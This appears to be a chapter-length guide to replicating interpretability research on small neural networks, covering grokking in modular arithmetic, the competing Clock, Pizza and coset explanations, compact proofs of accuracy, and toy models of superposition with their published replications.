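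Nanda and Lieberum suggest modular subtraction as a first project instead. The learner can use the identity $\cos(w(a-b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) + \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ to work out what to expect before looking, but can't just copy the published formulas. Multiplication modulo a prime is a harder variation. Power and colleagues point out that every non-zero number modulo $p$ is a power of a single number, so multiplication is addition of exponents modulo $p-1$ under different labels. The learner has to order the embedding's rows by exponent before taking the Fourier transform, or the tall bars will not appear.

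The analysis also works on models other than transformers. Nanda reproduced an earlier finding that a two-layer MLP can grok modular addition, and found the same algorithm in it. *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* describes another attempt with a very small network and reports wavy bands in the weight matrices that are visible without a Fourier transform. The loss curves were more complicated, with training and test loss sometimes moving in opposite directions.

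### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence. The first, which they label only suggestive, is that the whole network is periodic. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding has non-negligible components at six, and later parts of the network make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention patterns, neurons and logits all repeat at these frequencies.

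The weights that produce the logits provide the second kind. The matrix from neurons to logits has 512 columns, but ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error under 0.55 percent of its norm. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they found the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms that the algorithm requires. These terms explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance. The researchers also fitted the cosine formula above to the logits for all inputs, about 1.4 million numbers. With five fitted coefficients, the formula explains 95 percent of their variance.

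The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85 percent of their variance explained by products and sums of waves at a single frequency. The neurons also affect the logits mainly through their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 do so almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

The fourth kind of evidence comes from ablations.

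| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output reads from the neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

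The last row is the most persuasive, because without those ten directions the network does worse than a uniform guess among the 113 answers, which has a loss of 4.73. Several of the other changes improve the loss, which suggests that they delete leftovers from memorisation. But the intact network already gets every answer right, so even reducing its loss by 77 percent has no practical effect.

The researchers repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random seed. Each used three or four frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network; one used 40, 44 and 53. Bars at frequencies other than the published ones are therefore not a sign that a learner has made a mistake. Removing the important frequencies raised the loss in these four networks to between 6.5 and 11.

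Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and concluded that every one that generalised uses some version of this algorithm, though later teams found networks that do modular addition differently. The algorithm also fit some of Nanda and colleagues' own runs less closely than the main one. A network trained on 80 percent of the pairs appeared to use only two frequencies, and the cosine formula explained 63.9 percent of the variance in its logits. The procedure for selecting frequencies may have missed some, or the network may also have been doing something else.

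### Measuring the circuit before the test loss falls

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in the copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used the ablations to build two progress measures. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and is causally linked to it. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, in a study of networks learning to compute the parity of a few bits.

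Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except the constant term and the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms at the five important frequencies. It falls when the trigonometric circuit starts to work, even if memorised answers still interfere with the full network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the important frequencies. Removing them should barely affect a memorising network, because its solution is spread over many components, but should make a network that relies on the circuit do much worse.

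In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, so the network is memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss hardly move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is gradually replacing its memorised answers on the training data with computed ones, while its total squared weight shrinks. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the total squared weight drops sharply, the embedding concentrates on fewer frequencies, and test loss suddenly falls.

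The sudden improvement therefore comes late, in a phase the paper calls cleanup. The circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs, but the remains of the memorised solution were still causing errors on unseen pairs. This counts against an earlier suggestion that a grokking network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. The boundaries between phases are partly a matter of judgement. The 2022 write-up of the same work places the circuit's completion between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, overlapping with cleanup.

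Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value avoids this dependence, and Nanda and colleagues report that it gives broadly similar plots. But they have no threshold that would predict when the test loss will drop. Nanda told AXRP that he had concentrated on understanding the final network, and that what happened during training "just fell out". A learner should also start with the final network, because the training curves alone don't show which frequencies to track.

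### When the network does not grok

One explanation accounts for most failed attempts. A memorising solution needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas the trigonometric circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the circuit can achieve the same loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorisation still comes first because it is easier to learn. Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this account in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they used it to predict two new effects and then observed both. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising when it continues training on a much smaller dataset.

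With 60 percent or more of the pairs in the training set, the network generalises immediately. Training and test loss fall together, so there is no delay to study, although the finished network still uses the trigonometric algorithm. With 10 or 20 percent, the network memorises the training pairs and hasn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking appears at 30 to 50 percent in the published experiments.

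The right amount of training data depends on the task. For a modulus of 401, training on 20 or 30 percent of the pairs gives immediate generalisation. At 10 percent the network never generalises, even though it trains on about 16,000 pairs, roughly four times as many as the network for modulus 113. For a modulus of 53, the network did not generalise with the standard weight decay of 1, but it did with a weight decay of 5. A learner who changes the modulus therefore has to search again for a suitable amount of data. Nanda did this by hand for other tasks, repeatedly halving the interval between an amount that was too small and one that was too large. For adding five-digit numbers, he settled on 700 examples out of ten billion possible pairs.

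He also trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict repeated sequences, the task that produces induction heads. With fresh sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped suddenly and at the same time. With only 512 training sequences, the network grokked. Nanda concludes that grokking needs limited data, regularisation (a penalty on complexity such as weight decay) and an ability that networks acquire suddenly. In a later review of his own work, he calls grokking fragile and warns against relying on it to explain how language models learn. The large models he had in mind rarely see the same text twice.

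Leaving out weight decay is another common mistake. In the one-layer setup, the network then memorises the training data but never generalises, and its excluded loss never rises, which suggests that the circuit does not form at all. With a weight decay of 0.01 the network does grok, but it takes 60 times as long as with a weight decay of 1, so a learner who stops at epoch 40,000 would wrongly conclude that it had failed. The 2023 paper could add to the confusion because one passage appears to swap two figures. It states that less weight decay slows grokking, then gives about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, which contradicts both that statement and the paper's plots.

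Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their famous run on division, although it took close to a million steps. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to the overall size of the weights. They used that idea to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data.

Spikes in the loss come from rounding error. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest non-zero loss the usual function can return on a single example is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Once a network has memorised its data well enough to reach this level, the loss on some examples rounds to zero. Their gradients vanish too, so those examples stop influencing training and the network starts to get them wrong. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss fixed the problem in Nanda's setup. Many of his one-layer networks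 grokked without spikes, although other researchers had proposed that spikes helped cause grokking.

Other kinds of regularisation can mislead a learner who relies on the embedding plot. Networks trained with moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also grokked, but their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. No networks grokked with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty pushes the network to use few neurons, whereas the trigonometric algorithm uses many. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani instead applied an L1 penalty to the Fourier components of the embedding and unembedding. Their networks skipped the grokking delay and trained up to three times faster.

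## Re-examining arithmetic networks: later teams found different algorithms

Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT changed one component of the network and found a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, every position attended equally to every other, so attention could only add the inputs together. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but their outputs followed different formulas.

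### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the Clock. It multiplies the inputs' coordinates together, which ordinary attention can help to do but constant attention can't. The network with constant attention used a method they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions.

On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3 and 0 and 4 both add up to 4, and both have midpoints in the direction of 2 o'clock. The pair 10 and 6 also adds up to 4 modulo 12, but its midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to identify that line, regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

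Doubling the angle does both. Two o'clock is at 60 degrees and 8 o'clock at 240, and doubling either gives 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. The network can approximate this without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 11 and 5 (answer 4) and 1 and 7 (answer 8) both land there, so the network can't tell them apart. Numbers that are nearly opposite give a midpoint close to the centre and a weak signal. The logits of the two methods at one frequency differ by exactly this factor:

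$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The network makes up for the weakness by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 percent, compared with 100 percent for the ordinary network.

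### Telling the two methods apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of correct logits with } b-a=d}{\text{standard deviation of all correct logits}}$$

In an ideal Pizza network, the difference completely determines the correct logit, so $q$ is zero. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat values below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

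Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so the two responses should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa, so the responses generally differ. The average similarity was 99.37 percent in the constant-attention network and 33.36 percent in the ordinary one.

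The researchers also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75 percent might have looked like decent support for it.

They then trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

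### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

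A neuron with a given frequency narrows down the answer more loosely. It is active only when the answer lies within a certain arc of that frequency's circle, so it picks out a group of neighbouring numbers on that circle. Each frequency orders the numbers differently, so the overlap between the groups identifies the answer. Unlike the theorem, this works when the modulus is prime. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others. They also found that the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks.

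At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm even if they compute each frequency's contribution differently. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. This view is compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues found.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, makes the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The team downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group before the ReLU. If the Clock's attention had already added the angles, these inputs should trace a circle. In both networks they formed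 a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance. Both networks' neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, a pattern previously associated with the Pizza.

They support this with a theorem that assumes each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. This assumption rules out the Clock, because the Clock's $\cos(w(a+b))$ is not a sum of that kind. Their argument therefore depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. It fits well by the usual measures. When McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves of this form, the networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings.

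However, the two networks still differ sharply on Zhong and colleagues' measurements, which anyone who thinks they use the same algorithm has to explain. One possibility is that the remaining 1 percent of the variance matters more than its size suggests. A researcher could test this by taking the released Clock network and deleting every product of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ from the output of its attention heads, while leaving the sums in place. If the network still added correctly, multiplication in attention would not be essential to its method. If it failed, the network would need the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock. Repeating the two measurements on the modified network would also show whether the deleted products had caused the difference in scores.

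### Groups, representations and cosets

A similar dispute concerns a broader family of tasks, which involve groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which one element changes nothing and every element can be undone. The rule must also be associative, meaning that it doesn't matter how one brackets a longer combination. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: leaving it alone, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and reflecting it across one of three axes. Doing one symmetry after another always has the same effect as doing one of the six, but unlike in addition, the order matters. Below, $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$.

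A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for the two elements combined. For the triangle, one representation uses the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect the plane. A simpler one assigns 1 to the rotations (including leaving the triangle alone) and −1 to the reflections. Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations.

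A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the two symmetries that keep the triangle's top corner in place, leaving it alone and reflecting it across the vertical axis, form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same fixed element gives a coset. Applying the fixed element last divides the six symmetries into three pairs according to where they send the top corner, while applying it first pairs them according to which corner ends up at the top.

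### Two explanations of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two permutations, $a$ and $b$, from the 120 permutations of five objects (the group $S_5$). They proposed that a network stores a matrix for each permutation, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, where the representation $\rho$ maps each permutation to its matrix and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is highest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

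Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembled the evidence for modular addition. In the main network, the traces of two representations, the four-dimensional "standard" representation and the one-dimensional sign representation, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only these parts of the logits reduced the loss by 70 percent. The entries of the standard representation's product matrix $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance in the relevant neurons, but removing them raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a uniform guess. The team found the same algorithm across seven groups and two architectures, although the networks used different representations depending on the random seed.

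Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the $S_5$ setup and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that many neurons' inputs to the ReLU took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the best match to each neuron. Over 99 percent of neurons in their networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall.

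The triangle shows how such a neuron could work. Suppose it tests whether $ab$ sends the top corner to the lower left. It receives one number from $b$, depending on where $b$ sends the top corner, and another from $a$, depending on which corner $a$ sends to the lower left. These numbers cancel if the two corners match. A non-zero total means that $ab$ does not send the top corner to the lower left, so the network can lower the scores of all answers that do. Because the ReLU removes negative totals, a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. In $S_5$, 25 such tests, one for each object and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

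Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in the one-dimensional sign representation, where a matrix is just a number. They also explained why the logits had matched the traces. A network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ produces nearly the same pattern. For the triangle the agreement is exact:

| The symmetry that turns $c$ into $ab$ | Trace of its 2 × 2 matrix | Corners that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place |
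|---|---|---|
| None needed ($c$ is correct) | 2 | 3 |
| A reflection | 0 | 1 |
| A rotation by 120 or 240 degrees | −1 | 0 |

The count is always one more than the trace, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change a network's predictions. So you can't tell from a plot of the logits which of the two the network computes.

To go beyond correlations, Stander and colleagues intervened on 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of either permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as expected if all that matters is whether the contributions cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which also performs the second neuron's function, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

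### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained which of the many possible values a neuron assigns to its cosets, how these values relate to the output weights, or what the bias does.

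Wu and colleagues found a structure that fills many of these gaps. In the triangle's case, it would consist of three arrows from the centre to the corners. Each symmetry's matrix rearranges these arrows among themselves. A neuron uses two of them, $u$ and $v$, and a fixed vector $r$ that it shares with related neurons. Its input is

$$u^{\top}\rho(a)\,r \;-\; r^{\top}\rho(b)\,v$$

This is zero whenever $ab$ sends $v$ to $u$. When the input is positive, the neuron changes the logit of each answer $c$ in proportion to $-u^{\top}\rho(c)v$, which lowers the logit most for answers that send $v$ to $u$. The neuron therefore performs the coset test, using numbers from a representation. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had both the property that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues had noticed.

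The new account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one of the two four-dimensional representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other. The more common one needs a set of five arrows and thus 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of arrows, while the rarer one needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had tried out on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The aim is to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than it takes to run every input. The procedure has four steps:

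1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs where the lead exceeds that limit. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because step 3 measures the gap between the explanation and the real weights. A good explanation also saves work. The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so a single run establishes its lead for all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

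Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| Arrows, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Arrows, the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation | 91.7% |

The proofs based on arrows took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The time saved is of no practical use for networks this small, but it indicates that the explanation compresses what the network does. The 50.4 percent average comes from about half the networks getting a guarantee near 100 percent and the rest getting zero. In many of the networks that got zero, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs of arrows or a vector $r$ that differed across related neurons.

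The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof had to assume the worst case wherever the coset account did not specify a detail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The positive results are more informative, because a high guarantee is hard to get by accident.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results moved in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results Stander obtained support it only weakly.

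Theory has since confirmed part of the picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simplified network each neuron almost always settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). Its weights have the same simple form as in Wu and colleagues' account, with one vector on each side of the matrix. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair, so it doesn't show that ReLU networks must learn the arrows. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to multiplication modulo numbers such as 6, where multiplying by some elements cannot be undone.

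### What this means for a replication

A learner could rebuild Chughtai and colleagues' network, reproduce their plots of logits, embeddings and ablations, and still be wrong to conclude that the network multiplies matrices. The same plots fit a network that counts cosets, so reproducing a paper's figures doesn't rule out other explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem more generally. In its experiments, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several algorithms could match its internal states.

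It therefore helps to write down a rival explanation before running the tests, and to look for a measurement that would differ depending on which explanation is right. Modular addition is convenient for practising this. A learner who already has a working network can retrain it with constant attention, fit both the Clock and the Pizza formulas to its logits, and calculate distance irrelevance for both versions of the network. Zhong and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so the learner can check the measurements on those first. The learner can then plot the neurons' inputs before the ReLU, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did, and see whether the network with ordinary attention produces a circle or a disc.

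## Superposition in small autoencoders: six replications published with the paper

Researchers disagreed about the arithmetic networks because they had to work out, after training, how the networks had learned to represent their inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) chose the features themselves and studied how a network stored them. They found that small networks represented more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. This could help to explain why single neurons in larger models often respond to several unrelated things.

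### The model and its data

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers. It then multiplies $h$ by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU:

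$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. A column length near 1 means the network represents the feature, and a length near 0 means it does not. If two columns are not at right angles, activating one feature also changes the output for the other, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenter chooses:

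$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The first experiment compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A model without the ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features.

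The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile because it erases negative outputs. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Without the ReLU, the interference stays in the output and increases the loss by more than representing the extra features reduces it.

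### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two equally important features share one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Suppose the biases are zero and each feature is active with probability $p = 1-S$, independently of the other. The matrix is a pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the hidden value is $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(w_1h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(w_2h)$. An active feature is uniform on $[0,1]$, so its square averages $1/3$.

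**Store one feature, $W = (1, 0)$.** The first output is always right and the second is always zero. The error is $x_2^2$, which averages $1/3$ when the second feature is active and is zero otherwise. The expected loss is

$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{p}{3}$$

**Use opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$.** The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are right. If both are active, with values of 0.7 and 0.4 for example, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform numbers has density $2(1-t)$, so its square averages

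$$\int_0^1 2t^2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{2}{4} = \frac{1}{6}$$

There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so

$$L_{\text{opposite}} = p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

**Use equal weights, $W = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$.** Both outputs are now the average, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Each is wrong by half the difference between the features, so the squared errors add up to $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$. When both features are active, $(x_1-x_2)^2$ averages $1/6$, which gives an error of $1/12$. When only one is active, the error is half its square, which averages $1/6$, and this happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. Therefore

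$$L_{\text{equal}} = \frac{p^2}{12} + \frac{p(1-p)}{3}$$

| Probability that a feature is active | One feature | Opposite directions | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

Opposite directions give a lower loss than equal weights when $p^2/3 < p^2/12 + p(1-p)/3$. Multiplying by $12/p$ gives $4p < p + 4 - 4p$, so the condition is $p < 4/7$. Storing one feature never gives the lowest loss of the three.

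This comparison covers only three settings of the weights, and training isn't restricted to them. Making the opposite weights slightly longer reduces their loss and moves the boundary from 0.571 to about 0.582. Biases change the comparison more, because they let a network that stores one feature output the other's average value, $p/2$, instead of zero. Its loss then falls to $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for equal weights, which a bias doesn't improve. Equal weights therefore have lower loss than storing one feature only when the network has no biases.

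The result also depends on the features having varying strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the same case with features that are either on or off. When both are active, they cancel completely and the network misses both, so storing them in opposite directions gives an expected loss of $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for storing only one feature. Opposite directions give the lower loss only when $p$ is below $1/2$.

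### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues compared storing the first feature, storing the second, and storing both in opposite directions, while varying how important the second feature was. The calculation above extends easily to this case. If the second feature has importance $I$, no greater than 1, dropping it costs $Ip/3$ and opposite directions cost $(1+I)p^2/6$. Superposition therefore wins when

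$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

For a second feature a tenth as important as the first, this means a probability below about 0.18. At the boundary the two losses are equal but change at different rates, so the best setting jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, and they call the map of which setting is best a phase diagram.

They checked the diagram by training ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, discarding the one with the highest loss and averaging the rest. The trained networks showed the regions the theory predicted, although the corner where all three meet was blurred.

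### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They measured each feature's share of a dimension as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. A feature with an exact opposite scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps of one direction with all five add up to $5/2$, so each feature scores $2/5$.

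The scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can divide them into many small groups at right angles to one another, so that features interfere only within their own group. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. During training, features jumped from one share of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

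Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular geometry was partly specific to the toy model, and correlated features do disturb it. In their experiments, features that always appeared together tended to take directions at right angles, or side by side if there was less room. With even less room, the network stored only their sum. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on correlated features arranged them in a circle when the bottleneck was very narrow, and in opposite pairs only when the bottleneck had six or more dimensions.

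### Getting the published pictures

A learner can start with five features of equal importance, two dimensions and a 5 percent chance that each feature is active. The program draws fresh inputs at every step, so it needs no downloaded dataset or separate test set. When plotted as arrows, the five columns of $W$ should point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

A replication often won't match the published figure on the first attempt. Elhage and colleagues warn that two-dimensional models are much harder to optimise than three-dimensional ones. They had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. For a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks for each picture. A lopsided arrangement with one feature missing may therefore be a poor local solution rather than a bug. Comparing its loss with that of other runs will usually show which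 it is.

The starting biases also matter. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, reports in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* that his results looked significantly different unless he started the biases at zero. A learner who uses a library's default random biases could hit this problem without noticing they had made a choice.

Elhage and colleagues supply a notebook for some of the main figures. It isn't the original code, which they had to rewrite to run outside Anthropic, the AI company where most of them worked. The notebook is most useful for checking one's own version once that version runs.

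### The six reports

Elhage and colleagues invited comments from outside researchers who had already discussed the preliminary results with them, and published the comments below the paper. Six of the comments report replications.

| Replicators | What they reproduced | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All plots of the basic results and the phase change, and one on geometry | Phase diagrams for other activation functions |
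| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The basic results and the phase change | An exact solution for two features in one dimension, and a new phase |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Basic results, shares of a dimension, and jumps during training | No new result |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Key graphs of the basic results, and plots from very small models that fit the account of geometry and training | No new result |
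| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | "Several" results, which they do not list | A way to train networks whose neurons mostly respond to one feature |
| Marius Hobbhahn | The basic results and the whole section on hidden layers with a ReLU | Further experiments on memorisation |

The first replicators reimplemented the experiments from an early draft without using the authors' code, so a bug in that code would probably have made their results differ. Wu and Mossing wrote that the results were "surprisingly easy to replicate", and the authors replied that this made them more confident that their more surprising findings did not come from a bug. Hobbhahn's report came later, because it also covers a follow-up paper from January 2023.

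McGrath calculated the expected loss for every pair of weights in the two-feature case, leaving out the biases. The original theory had compared only three chosen settings. The ReLU complicates the calculation because it puts a kink in the function being averaged, so he integrated only over the inputs for which the output is positive, where the ReLU changes nothing.

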